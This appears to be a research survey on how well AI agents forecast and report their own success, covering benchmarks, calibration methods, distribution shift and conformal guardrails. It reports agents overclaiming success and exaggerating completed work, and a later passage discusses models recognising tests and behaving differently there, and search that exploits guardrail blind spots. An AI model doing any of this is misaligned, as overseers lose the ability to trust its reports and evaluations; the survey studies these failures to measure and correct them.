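Newer models succeed at much harder tasks, but many still overrate their work. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an electric aircraft or speeding up a database, with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. The agents could test their solutions on some cases, and graders then scored the solutions on hidden ones. Claude Fable 5.2 did best, with 54.6% of the attainable score, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 44.2%. On average, the models overestimated their scores on the hidden cases by 21 points, with a range from 13 (Beam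 1.0) to 40 (Gemini 4 Argon).

Scores were 18 points higher on the visible cases than on the hidden ones, so the models' forecasts were about as wrong as if the models had expected the same score on both. This is an example of the optimizer's curse, since the agents could keep whichever version scored best on the visible cases. The visible scores were still useful for comparing attempts. Using them to choose among eight attempts gave about half the improvement that a perfect choice would have given.

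Cole and colleagues rejected tasks that leading agents already did well, which probably exaggerates overconfidence, as it does on *Humanity's Last Exam*. The agents also forecast scores rather than probabilities, so their forecasts show optimism about quality but do not measure calibration in the strict sense.

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked agents to rate their own reimplementations of existing programs without access to the official tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their work by about 20 points on average, and their ratings had little connection with their actual scores. In a later round, GPT-5.6 Sol also overrated its work, but Opus 5 mostly underrated its own. Opus 5 scored 96.8% on average in that round, so it had almost no room to overrate itself.

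The same agents were pessimistic about how long they would take. GPT-5.5 predicted an average of 72 minutes per program and took 17.5, while Opus 4.8 predicted 99 minutes and took 85. Both models guessed about an hour and a half for almost every program, and Opus 4.8 was closer because it happened to work for about that long. Newer models, including Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, also tended to overestimate their time. General optimism therefore doesn't explain why agents overrate their results.

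Agents seldom misjudge whether they have succeeded when they can check their work conclusively. *AutoformBench* (2026) has agents write mathematics in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify each proof. In 2,959 of 2,969 final reports, models including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 correctly stated whether they had solved the problem. The other ten reports were false claims of success. The agents made these yes-or-no reports after finishing their work, so the results show that they can recognise success, but not that they can predict it.

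Few tasks come with a proof checker, and judging a long run from its record alone is difficult even for a separate model. *AgentHorizon* (2026) tested how well models could judge whether long computer-use tasks had succeeded. GPT-5.5 did best, with a balanced accuracy of 80.9%, where guessing would give 50%. Without tools for inspecting the record, it scored 68.6%. However, access to these tools lowered the accuracy of Qwen 3.6 27B, a smaller open model, from 77.6% to 70.4%.

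Agents also make unfounded claims of success in ordinary use. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites a review of 20,574 coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reports made up about 23% of the episodes of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic now scores false claims of completion in its system cards, and OpenAI lists exaggerating success among GPT-5.6's misbehaviours in coding work.

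### Why agents overrate their chances

Small errors compound over long tasks. An agent that must get 50 steps right, with an independent 99% chance at each, will succeed about 61% of the time. If it believes the chance is 99.5%, it will expect to succeed 78% of the time, so half a point of overconfidence per step becomes 17 points for the task. The agent's confidence at the last step is a particularly poor guide to whether the task succeeded. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, point out that an early mistake, such as choosing the wrong tool, can spoil everything that follows while the agent remains confident in its conclusion. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, adds that the mistake may lie in how the agent read the request.

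Compounding makes overconfidence worse on long tasks, but it can't be the whole cause, because Barkan and colleagues found overconfidence on Python tasks that a model answers in one step. An agent can also notice and fix an early mistake, so its errors don't necessarily accumulate as the simple calculation assumes.

Some tools can make a model more confident in wrong answers. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, with and without tools, and measured its average confidence on questions it got wrong in every set-up. On HotpotQA questions, this was 86% without tools, 91% when they prompted the model to search, and 97% after they had also trained it to search. On competition mathematics from 2024, average confidence fell from 97% without tools to 92% when the model was prompted to use a code interpreter, and to 87% after training. They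 suggest the tools differ because faulty code usually produces an error message, whereas a search nearly always returns results, which the model takes as support for its answer.

That explanation is plausible, and it fits the accurate reports in Lean. But Xuan and colleagues tested search only on factual questions and the interpreter only on mathematics, so the type of question may explain part of the difference. Searching also raised accuracy on HotpotQA from 19% to 27%, so some increase in confidence was reasonable. Even with the interpreter, the model was far too confident, with 87% confidence in answers that were all wrong.

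Kaddour and colleagues propose that a reviewer anchors on the finished work. In one of their cases, a forecaster who had seen only the task gave it a 45% chance of success, because the agent would have to know the exact name of an obscure browser setting. A reviewer who saw the finished code found its logic sound and gave it 82%, but the code failed. The slightly better discrimination between successes and failures before the work also supports this explanation, though not conclusively. A simple preference for one's own work doesn't fit the data, because although GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own solutions higher than Gemini's (74% against 51%), Gemini 3 Pro rated GPT's solutions higher than its own (91% against 72%).

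*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) found a cruder failure, in which an agent that judged its own progress approved whatever it had done. It did so even when the task was to build a web page with five simple requirements that it could have checked by reading the page. A separate judge did much better on that task. On another task, where the record contained no direct evidence of success, the same judge accepted 40% of the changes that had made the work worse. A separate judge therefore helps mainly when it has evidence to check.

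### Correcting the forecasts

Users of a commercial model that hides its token probabilities can only change the prompt or recalibrate the confidence the model states. Matsnev shows that a prompt can at least separate two kinds of doubt. An agent asked to "find me a shirt" may be unsure because there are many shirts or because the user named no size, and it needs to ask the user only in the second case. Matsnev's prompt has the agent state its confidence in the next action and its uncertainty about the request as separate numbers, and ask the user when that uncertainty is high. The prompt was tested on simulated household tasks, half of them deliberately vague. Averaged over five models including GPT-5.1, it improved the F1 score, a combined measure of how well the agent decides when to ask, by 73% over a prompt that asked for a single number.

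An analyst with access to token probabilities can use the whole run instead of just the agent's final statement. Zhang and colleagues turn these probabilities into 48 measurements, such as the model's uncertainty at the first and last steps and how much it changed in between. A logistic regression then estimates the chance of success from these measurements. The table compares a sparser version of the regression, which keeps only the most useful measurements, with the agent's stated confidence.

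| Questions | ECE, stated | ECE, whole run | AUROC, stated | AUROC, whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (facts) | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.655 | 0.752 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.593 | 0.706 |
| *Humanity's Last Exam* | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.614 | 0.644 |

On the last set, the ECE fell by more than 60 points while the AUROC barely changed, so nearly all the improvement came from predicting failure more often. On the other two, the method also became better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. A model graded the agents' answers and agreed with human experts 90–95% of the time, so an ECE as small as 0.031 is within the grading error.

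Zhang and colleagues got stable results from the method with only 100 to 400 example runs. It works less well on tasks it was not trained on. A version trained on SimpleQA had an ECE of 0.304 on GPQA. But a version trained on seven sets of questions together had an ECE of 0.118 on GAIA, a test of general assistants that it had not seen. A version trained on GAIA itself had a worse ECE (0.142) but a better Brier score (0.233 against 0.245). The agents ran on older models such as GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

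*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) uses the network's internal activity when the agent chooses an action to predict success. For three small open models working with command lines, databases and Python, this worked better than methods based on the text or its token probabilities. It also requires access that commercial developers rarely give.

A more direct remedy is to reward agents for accurate forecasts. Xuan and colleagues began with the reward that Damani and colleagues had used for single answers, which gives a point for a correct answer and subtracts a Brier penalty. With small models trained to search, this reward lowered accuracy in eight of nine comparisons. Qwen2.5-3B fell from 43% to 22% on one set of factual questions. This is probably because an agent that has a 10% chance of success, and honestly reports it, receives an average reward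 of only 0.01 for trying, barely more than for giving up.

Their alternative widens the gap between right and wrong answers. With $q$ for the stated probability, the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + \beta_1\bigl(1-(1-q)^2\bigr) & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ -\beta_2\,q^2 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

A correct answer now earns at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0. If $\beta_1 = \beta_2 = 1$, an honest attempt with a chance $p$ of success earns $p + p^2$ on average, or 0.11 at $p = 0.1$. The two weights need to be equal for honesty to pay, because the model's best statement is

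$$q = \frac{\beta_1\,p}{\beta_1\,p + \beta_2\,(1-p)}$$

With $\beta_1$ twice as large as $\beta_2$, a model with an even chance of being right would do best to state 67%.

On the same factual questions, this reward cut Qwen2.5-3B's ECE from 0.53 to 0.30 and raised its AUROC from 0.60 to 0.70, and accuracy rose slightly. An ECE of 0.30 is still very poor. In tests with a code interpreter, the reward cut ECE from 0.15 to 0.06 on ordinary mathematics problems but only from 0.69 to 0.57 on harder competition problems. Xuan and colleagues trained models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, and only on questions with short answers.

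Both of these rewards score confidence in a final answer. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) instead trained an agent to predict at every step whether the whole task would succeed. The agent, based on Qwen2.5-7B, attempted each simulated household task six times. It stated a probability of success with each action, and the reward depended on how closely that probability matched the result of the attempt.

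Training reduced the ECE from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the exact reward, without affecting how often the agent succeeded. Much of this improvement came from the agent learning that it usually fails. Over the first three steps of a task, the untrained agent had a Brier score of 0.229 and the trained agents scored between 0.137 and 0.157, while always stating the average success rate of 20% would give 0.161. Discrimination also improved somewhat, with the AUROC over those steps rising from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the 10% of early steps where the agent was most confident, 56–66% belonged to successful attempts, up from 49% before training.

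Hathidara also compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, which removes differences in difficulty. The household agent did not detectably improve on this measure. It had learned which tasks it was likely to fail, which helps it decide what to attempt. But it had not learned to tell which of its attempts were going wrong, which it would need to know to stop or call for help. In text adventure games, training did improve this ability at the start of an attempt, but the advantage faded as the game went on. A 14-billion-parameter version of the household agent also improved, with its AUROC rising from 0.70 to 0.73, but Hathidara had fewer test tasks for it. All these environments are text-based and end with a clear result, and the agents are far weaker than those that now work for hours on engineering problems.

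## Whether calibration survives new conditions

A calibration test measures how well calibrated a system is on the cases in the test. A developer who uses last month's results to correct an agent's forecasts needs the correction to hold next month, when the agent may face different users, different tools and harder tasks. A difference between the conditions in testing and in use is called a distribution shift, and how much it harms calibration depends on what has changed.

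### Three kinds of shift

Let $x$ stand for everything the predictor can see about a case, and let $Y$ equal 1 if the event happens.

Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, but each input leads to the event as often as before. A predictor that outputs the exact probability for every input stays calibrated, but one that is calibrated only on average may not. The earlier guardrail gave every action a 2% probability of harm, which matched the overall rate in its test cases of 900 harmless file reads and 100 deletions, 20 of which were harmful. If half the actions in use are deletions, 10% of all actions will cause harm, but the guardrail will still output 2%.

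Under label shift, the base rate of the event changes, but the cases in which it happens look the same as before, and so do the cases in which it doesn't. Bayes' rule in odds form shows the effect:

$$\frac{P(Y=1 \mid x)}{P(Y=0 \mid x)} = \frac{P(x \mid Y=1)}{P(x \mid Y=0)} \times \frac{P(Y=1)}{P(Y=0)}$$

Label shift changes the base odds but not the factor by which the evidence multiplies them. Suppose a predictor correctly states 80% where the base rate is 50%. Its stated odds are 4 to 1 and the base odds are 1 to 1, so the evidence multiplies the odds by 4. If the base rate falls to 5%, the base odds become 1 to 19. The correct odds are then 4 to 19, a probability of 4/23, or about 17%.

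For a guardrail, a rise in the rate of harmful actions is more dangerous than a fall. Suppose the guardrail is calibrated where 5% of actions cause harm, and attackers then raise the rate to 50%. If it rates an action's probability of harm at 1% (odds of 1 to 99), the real odds are 19 times higher, which gives a probability of about 16%.

Label shift doesn't change the ranking of cases, so the AUROC stays the same, and a developer who knows the new base rate can correct every forecast with the formula. Comparing two models can sometimes reveal miscalibration before any outcomes are known. In the earlier example from Kong and colleagues, the two models' forecasts average 40% and 50%. A trader who made the right bets against both would profit on average whatever happened, so at least one model must be miscalibrated. The contradiction doesn't show which one, and if neither model accounts for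 a shift, their forecasts may not contradict each other.

Under concept shift, the relation between the inputs and the event changes. For example, if a company stops making nightly backups, a deletion that used to be recoverable now destroys data. The command looks the same as before, so the developer cannot detect the problem from the inputs and has to hear about the change or see new outcomes.

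### How far the harm rate can rise

A simple bound limits the damage from covariate shift. Sort the cases into kinds. Let kind $k$ make up a share $p_k$ of the tested cases and $q_k$ of the cases in use, and let $h_k$ be the share of its cases that end in harm, in testing and in use alike. If no kind is more than $w$ times as common in use as in testing, then $q_k \le w\,p_k$ for every kind, and so

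$$\underbrace{\sum_k q_k h_k}_{\text{harm rate in use}} \;\le\; w \underbrace{\sum_k p_k h_k}_{\text{tested harm rate}}$$

In the guardrail example, deletions rise from 10% of actions to 50%, so $w$ is 5. The tested harm rate was 2%, so the bound is 10%. The actual rate is also 10%, because all the harm comes from deletions, whose share grew most. A developer who knows the new mix of actions can calculate the harm rate directly. The bound is useful when they know only a limit on how much the mix can change.

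The same argument works for calibration error, but only if the developer measures the error within each kind. The guardrail's overall ECE was zero in testing, so multiplying it by five gives a limit of zero, yet the guardrail's 2% estimate is 8 points too low in use. Measured within each kind, the error was 2 points on reads and 18 points on deletions, an average of 3.6 points in testing. Five times that average gives a valid limit of 18 points.

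The bound is useless if some kind of case never occurred in testing, because $w$ is then infinite. It is also weak when $w$ is large. A tested harm rate of 0.1% with $w = 100$ guarantees only that the rate in use is at most 10%. Defining kinds broadly, for example as "deletions", keeps $w$ small, but the harm rate within a kind may then change, for instance if more of the deleted files lack backups. A constant harm rate is more plausible with narrower kinds, but more of them will have no test cases.

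### Distorted images

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) is the benchmark study of calibration under shift. The researchers trained image classifiers on clean pictures and tested them on copies with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths. They compared several methods, including temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by a single number, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. A temperature above 1 makes every prediction less confident. The developer chooses the temperature using held-out data from the original distribution.

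The table gives the ECE across the distorted versions of two image collections.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Accuracy and calibration worsened for every method as the distortion grew. Temperature scaling worked well on clean and slightly distorted images but much less well on badly distorted ones. Averaging the predictions of ten separately trained networks degraded least, probably because the networks' predictions differ more on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. Single networks with twice as many filters did no better than the ordinary ones, so extra size alone doesn't explain the advantage.

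A correction can also make calibration worse. When Ovadia and colleagues randomly replaced some of the categories in ad-click data, temperature scaling raised the median expected calibration error from 0.097 to 0.113. In a test on bacterial DNA that included classes missing from the training data, even the best method's predictions made with at least 90% confidence were right less than 65% of the time.

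### Language models across languages, subjects and tasks

Temperature scaling has the same weakness in language models. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four open models on multiple-choice questions. They calibrated the models either on questions of the same kind or, in a cross-domain setting, on a general collection of instructions and answers. They also tested their own method, CALM, which fine-tunes a model to spread its probabilities more evenly while still fitting its training answers. The table gives the ECE.

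| Model | No correction | Temperature scaling, same domain | Temperature scaling, cross-domain | CALM, cross-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.178 | 0.022 | 0.251 | 0.105 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.029 | 0.095 | 0.038 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.061 | 0.088 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.056 | 0.274 | 0.082 |

Across domains, temperature scaling worsened the calibration of two of the four models. CALM improved calibration for all four, but Mistral's accuracy dropped from 59.8% to 51.6%, and the results for Llama and Mistral varied considerably between training runs.

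Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, calibrated nine small reasoning models without an answer key. Each model answered every calibration question twice. The researchers used whether the two answers agreed to learn how a confidence signal relates to the chance of agreement, which they treated as a stand-in for the chance of being right. One version took its signal from the model's token probabilities, and another learned a new signal from the model's internal activity. After calibration, both versions needed only one answer per question. The table compares the ECE when calibration and test questions came from the same collection and when they came from different ones.

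| Source of confidence | Maths, same | Maths, different | General questions, same | General questions, different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, uncorrected | 0.102 | 0.101 | 0.293 | 0.290 |
| Token probabilities, corrected | 0.045 | 0.140 | 0.094 | 0.180 |
| Internal activity, corrected | 0.046 | 0.095 | 0.119 | 0.157 |
| Agreement with 100 further answers | 0.037 | 0.035 | 0.144 | 0.141 |

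The correction for token probabilities worked very well on familiar maths problems, but on a different collection it was worse than using the raw probabilities. Asking the model 100 more times was unaffected by the change because it doesn't rely on a correction fitted to earlier data, but it takes a lot of computation. A change of language did less damage. On maths problems in eight languages, calibrating on one group of languages and testing on another gave an ECE of 0.076 for the version based on internal activity, against 0.135 for uncorrected token probabilities. Zollo and colleagues note that any such shift voids their method's formal guarantee, which in any case covers only agreement between answers, not correctness.

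Training a model to state its confidence can carry over further. In *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026), a model states one probability before it reasons and another after it answers. Training compares the earlier estimate with the share of the model's attempts at that question that succeed, and the later one with whether that particular answer is right. The researchers trained only on maths problems and then tested the final estimates on three other kinds of question. These are the ECEs for a 30-billion-parameter model:

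| Training | Maths | GPQA (science) | TriviaQA (trivia) | SimpleQA (obscure facts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for right answers only | 0.162 | 0.400 | 0.418 | 0.942 |
| Added Brier term, estimate after answering | 0.029 | 0.130 | 0.144 | 0.437 |
| Estimate before reasoning only | 0.023 | 0.190 | 0.183 | 0.756 |
| CALIBER, estimates before and after | 0.022 | 0.025 | 0.111 | 0.399 |

The three calibrated versions did almost equally well on maths but very differently elsewhere. The model that gave only an early estimate scored like a model that states about 80% for every question. It was right on 83% of the maths problems, so its ECE there was tiny, but on SimpleQA it was right only 5% of the time and apparently still stated about 80%. This problem was detectable before any shift, because the model's AUROC on maths was 0.51, barely better than chance. CALIBER did much better, but it too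 was badly overconfident on SimpleQA.

In an experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, Finlay and colleagues swapped the training targets of the two estimates. On maths, the swapped version had a slightly lower ECE than CALIBER (0.024 against 0.028), but on SimpleQA its ECE was much higher (0.529 against 0.296). A developer who tested only on maths might have picked the version that was much worse calibrated on unfamiliar questions.

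A shift can also damage discrimination, which is harder to repair. *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* (2026) tested how well confidence signals detect errors when models pick out names in financial text. The AUROC of the initially best signal fell from 0.922 to 0.633 and 0.615 on two other kinds of text. A signal from a weaker model fell less, from 0.801 to 0.690 and 0.721, so it was the better choice after the shift. On very hard biomedical questions, *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) found an AUROC of about 0.5, which recalibration cannot repair.

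### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on calibrated probabilities. Instead of a single answer, it returns a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen frequency, say 90%. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, credit the method to Vovk and colleagues, who developed it in the 1990s. Its most practical form works as follows:

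1. Choose a score that is high when an answer fits the model's prediction badly, such as 1 minus the probability that the model gives to that answer.
2. Calculate the score of the correct answer in each of $n$ held-out cases.
3. Sort these scores and take the $k$th lowest as the threshold, where $k$ is $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$ rounded up and $\alpha$ is the acceptable rate of misses.
4. For a new case, return every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

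With 99 held-out cases and $\alpha = 10\%$, $k$ is 90. If the 90th lowest score is 0.85, the system returns every answer that the model gives a probability of at least 15%.

The guarantee requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition. If there are no ties, the correct answer's score in the new case is then equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks among the old and new scores. It has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the correct answer. The argument works even if the model's probabilities are terrible, although the sets may then be too large to be useful.

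This 90% is an average over all cases, so it can hide the failures that matter. If 2% of actions cause harm, a guardrail that always returns the set containing only "harmless" is right 98% of the time but misses every harmful action. A developer can instead calibrate on harmful actions alone. Suppose the developer has 99 past harmful actions and blocks any new action whose rating is at least as high as the tenth-lowest rating among them. By the same argument about ranks, a new harmful action has a 10% chance of getting through. The ratings don't need to be calibrated, but the new harmful actions must resemble the old ones.

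When exchangeability fails, prediction intervals can contain the true value less often than intended. Tibshirani and colleagues tested this on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections. Intervals with a target of 90% contained the true value 90.2% of the time on ordinary test data, but only 82.2% of the time after the researchers shifted the mix of test cases.

Their weighted version repairs covariate shift. It gives each held-out case a weight equal to the ratio $w(x)$ of its frequency in use to its frequency in testing, and sets the threshold from the weighted scores. With the true weights, coverage returned to 90.8%. But it varied more from one trial to the next, because a few heavily weighted cases then do most of the work. A common rule of thumb for the effective number of cases is

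$$\hat n = \frac{\bigl(\sum_i w(x_i)\bigr)^2}{\sum_i w(x_i)^2}$$

In the guardrail example, each deletion has a weight of 5 and each read a weight of 5/9, so the 1,000 test cases have an effective sample size of about 360. The method also assumes that the relation between inputs and outcomes hasn't changed. Tibshirani and colleagues say that developers can estimate the weights if they have many unlabelled cases from the new conditions.

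An adaptive version by Gibbs and Candès (2021) doesn't need the weights. As *Robust Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift via Physics-Informed Structural Causal Model* (2024) explains, it uses past misses to adjust the target for the next step. Let $e_t$ be 1 if the set at step $t$ missed the right answer and 0 if it did not. The next step then uses the target

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - e_t)$$

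where $\gamma$ is a small positive number. A miss lowers the target and so makes the next set larger. If the system returns every possible answer when $\alpha_t$ is 0 or less, and none when it is 1 or more, $\alpha_t$ can never stray far outside the range from 0 to 1. Adding up the changes over $T$ steps then shows that the average miss rate is within $(1+\gamma)/(\gamma T)$ of $\alpha$, however the data change. With $\gamma = 0.01$, that is about one percentage point after 10,000 steps.

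Like Foster and Vohra's guarantee, this one covers only the long-run average and requires the system to learn the right answer after each step. *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (2023) also assumes such feedback and gives the example of a legged robot, which finds out whether it judged the ground correctly by walking over it. Other agents may not get this feedback, for example if they leak a password and never find out.

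### When the model changes

The model can change while the data stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) kept the weights of eight small language models fixed and ran them in twelve configurations, combining three levels of quantisation (storing a model's numbers less precisely to save memory) with four temperatures. They calibrated conformal prediction in one configuration and used it in another, on four sets of questions with fixed answer options.

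The table gives the average coverage with a target of 90%, when the models ran with heavy quantisation and a temperature of 0.5.

| Questions | Calibrated in the same configuration | Calibrated in another, average | Calibrated in another, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (hard academic questions) | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14 (text classification) | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

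Coverage on the other dataset, which tests commands for mobile phones, stayed within a few percentage points of the target on average. Low temperatures caused the most trouble because they can push the right answer's probability below the threshold. Suppose a model gives two answers probabilities of 80% and 20%, and the 20% answer is right. At a threshold of 15%, the prediction set includes it. Halving the temperature squares both probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, which reduces 20% to about 6%, so the prediction set excludes the right answer.

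The size of the effect was hard to predict. In one comparison on DBpedia-14, the worst mismatch left one model with 22% coverage and another with 89%. Using the highest of the twelve thresholds restored the target coverage in nearly every case, but it made the answer sets larger and required the developer to list the possible configurations in advance. The audit covers only models of up to about 7 billion parameters, but it is good evidence that a calibration result applies only to the set-up tested, and that a developer should repeat the test after changing the set-up.

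Further training affects calibration more than the settings do. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tracked two image classifiers during training and Llama3-8B during fine-tuning on science questions. Each model's expected calibration error (ECE) was lowest early on, then rose while accuracy improved only slightly.

### Shifts that an agent causes

Weighted conformal prediction assumes that the conditions of use don't depend on the calibration data. An agent that learns breaks this assumption, because its past results influence what it does next and therefore the data it encounters next. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) calls this feedback covariate shift. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) describes a similar problem in robotics, where a threshold calibrated under one control policy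 isn't directly valid for the next because the new policy takes the machine along different paths. The paper addresses this by adding a margin that depends on how far the new policy could change those paths.

An agent does have one advantage over an outside observer of a shift. As Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conformal Policy Control*, it may not know how the world will respond to an action, but it knows how much more often its new policy would take that action than its old one. Let $\pi_0(a \mid x)$ and $\pi_1(a \mid x)$ be the probabilities that the old and new policies take action $a$ in situation $x$, and let $\ell$ be the resulting harm. Then

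$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_1}[\ell] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[\frac{\pi_1(a \mid x)}{\pi_0(a \mid x)}\,\ell\right]$$

if the two policies face the same situations and the old policy sometimes takes every action that the new one might. The ratio plays the part of $w$ in the earlier bound. Prinster and colleagues put a cap on it and use data from a safe old policy to choose the highest cap that keeps expected harm within the user's limit. The agent then draws actions from the new policy and rejects some at random, so that the mix respects the cap. In experiments on designing molecules, moderate limits on risk even improved the results, because the agent wasted fewer trials on designs that could not work.

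The method suits gradual change. An action the old policy never took has an infinite ratio, so no finite cap allows it. The guarantee also requires the environment to stay the same, and it limits harm only on average. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) aims instead for a limit that holds with high probability, and points out that reweighting individual cases doesn't fully account for data that depend on one another.

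Over a long task, small changes in a policy can make a sequence of choices much more likely. If a new policy makes each of 50 choices at most 1.1 times as likely as before, the whole sequence can become $1.1^{50}$, or about 117, times as likely. A tested failure rate of 1% per task then gives no guarantee for the new policy, because 117 times 1% is more than 100%. Bengio and colleagues' bounds for changing data don't depend on this ratio, but they require a prior that gives some weight to the true theory.

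Search causes a more targeted shift. Because of the optimizer's curse, an agent that looks for the best plan its guardrail will approve tends to find plans whose risk the guardrail underestimates. Prinster and colleagues warn of the same bias when choosing between policies. The ratio $w$ can be large. Suppose one tested action in 1,000 is harmful but approved. If search makes such actions half of those the agent proposes, they are 500 times as common in use as in testing.

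A capable model could also recognise tests and behave more carefully in them, because test tasks often differ from real ones in small ways, such as having tidier files or invented company names. Whether a case is a test then affects the outcome. Every real case is of a kind that never occurred in testing, so $w$ is infinite and test cases are no longer exchangeable with real ones. This can happen without any intent to deceive, since the model may have learned different habits for different surroundings. More test cases of the same sort would not help. A developer can instead check a random sample of the agent's real actions, chosen after the agent has acted so that nothing marks them out in advance, but this finds harm only after it has happened.

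## How to measure the miscalibration that affects decisions

Given a representative sample of an agent's forecasts and results, most researchers report the expected calibration error (ECE). A low ECE limits how much an agent can lose by trusting its own probabilities, but two agents with the same ECE can lose very different amounts. Estimates of ECE also depend on how the evaluator groups the forecasts. Theorists have proposed several replacements, but the measures most closely tied to decisions are the hardest to estimate.

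### Why ECE is unstable

Tiny changes in an agent's forecasts can cause huge changes in its ECE. Suppose that half of an agent's tasks succeed. If the agent gives every task a 50% chance, its ECE is zero. If it instead gives 49% to every task that will fail and 51% to every task that will succeed, each forecast moves by one percentage point, but the ECE jumps to 0.49, because none of the tasks rated at 49% succeed and all of those rated at 51% do. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) uses a similar example to show this.

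The binned ECE depends on an arbitrary choice of bins. With ten equal bins, forecasts of 49% and 51% fall on opposite sides of a boundary, and the binned ECE is 0.49. With nine or eleven bins, they share the middle bin, where the average forecast and the success rate are both 50%, so the binned ECE is zero. Choosing better bins can't solve the problem in general. *Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2025) cites a proof that for any binning scheme there is some classifier whose binned error differs from its true error by at least 0.49.

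Computing the ECE without bins is no better. Bairaktari and colleagues consider a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose forecasts are spread evenly between one third and two thirds. If it states them to many decimal places, no value repeats, so each forecast forms its own group with an observed frequency of 0% or 100%. The sample ECE is then about 0.48, whether the sample has a hundred cases or a million, although the true ECE is zero.

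The difficulty disappears if the agent states only a few different values. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) prove in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* that a procedure which guarantees a low ECE for any data must usually produce forecasts with a limited number of values. A language model that writes its confidence in multiples of 10% meets this condition, but one that outputs token probabilities does not.

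### Equal errors, unequal harm

Even an exact ECE would be a poor guide to harm. For example, an agent that gains 1 from success and loses 9 from failure attempts a task only if it puts the chance of success above 90%. In each row of this table, its stated probability is wrong by ten percentage points.

| States | Real success rate | Decision | Expects | Gets | Loss from trusting the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
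| 50% | 60% | Leaves the task | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 85% | 95% | Leaves the task | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 95% | 85% | Attempts it | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 100% | 90% | Attempts it | +1 | 0 | 0 |

The ECE is 0.10 in every row. The error at 50% has no effect. The error at 100% makes the agent far too optimistic about its results but doesn't lead it to a worse decision. Only errors that move the forecast across the threshold make the decision worse, and among these, only overconfidence leads the agent to take an action it should have avoided.

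Averaging can also hide a serious error on some tasks. If the agent is calibrated on 80% of its tasks but states a 91% chance of success on the other 20%, where it succeeds 81% of the time, its ECE is only 0.02. Yet it attempts all of those overrated tasks and loses an average of 0.9 on each. Selective errors can arise even when no designer wants to influence decisions, since Feng and Tang note that ordinary neural networks often give probabilities too close to 0 or 1.

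### Calibration decision loss

The loss in the table's last column has a simple formula. If success gains $G$ and failure loses $L$, the threshold for attempting a task is $t = L/(G+L)$. Let $q$ be the real success rate among tasks with stated probability $\hat p$, and write $(x)_+$ for $x$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. By trusting its forecasts, the agent loses on average

$$(G+L)\;\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\,\underbrace{(t-q)_+\,\mathbf{1}[\hat p > t]}_{\text{attempts that don't pay}} \;+\; \underbrace{(q-t)_+\,\mathbf{1}[\hat p \le t]}_{\text{missed opportunities}}\Bigr]$$

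An error in a stated probability leads to a wrong decision only if the stated probability and the real rate are on opposite sides of the decision threshold. The expected utility lost depends on how far the real rate is from the threshold, not on how far it is from the stated probability.

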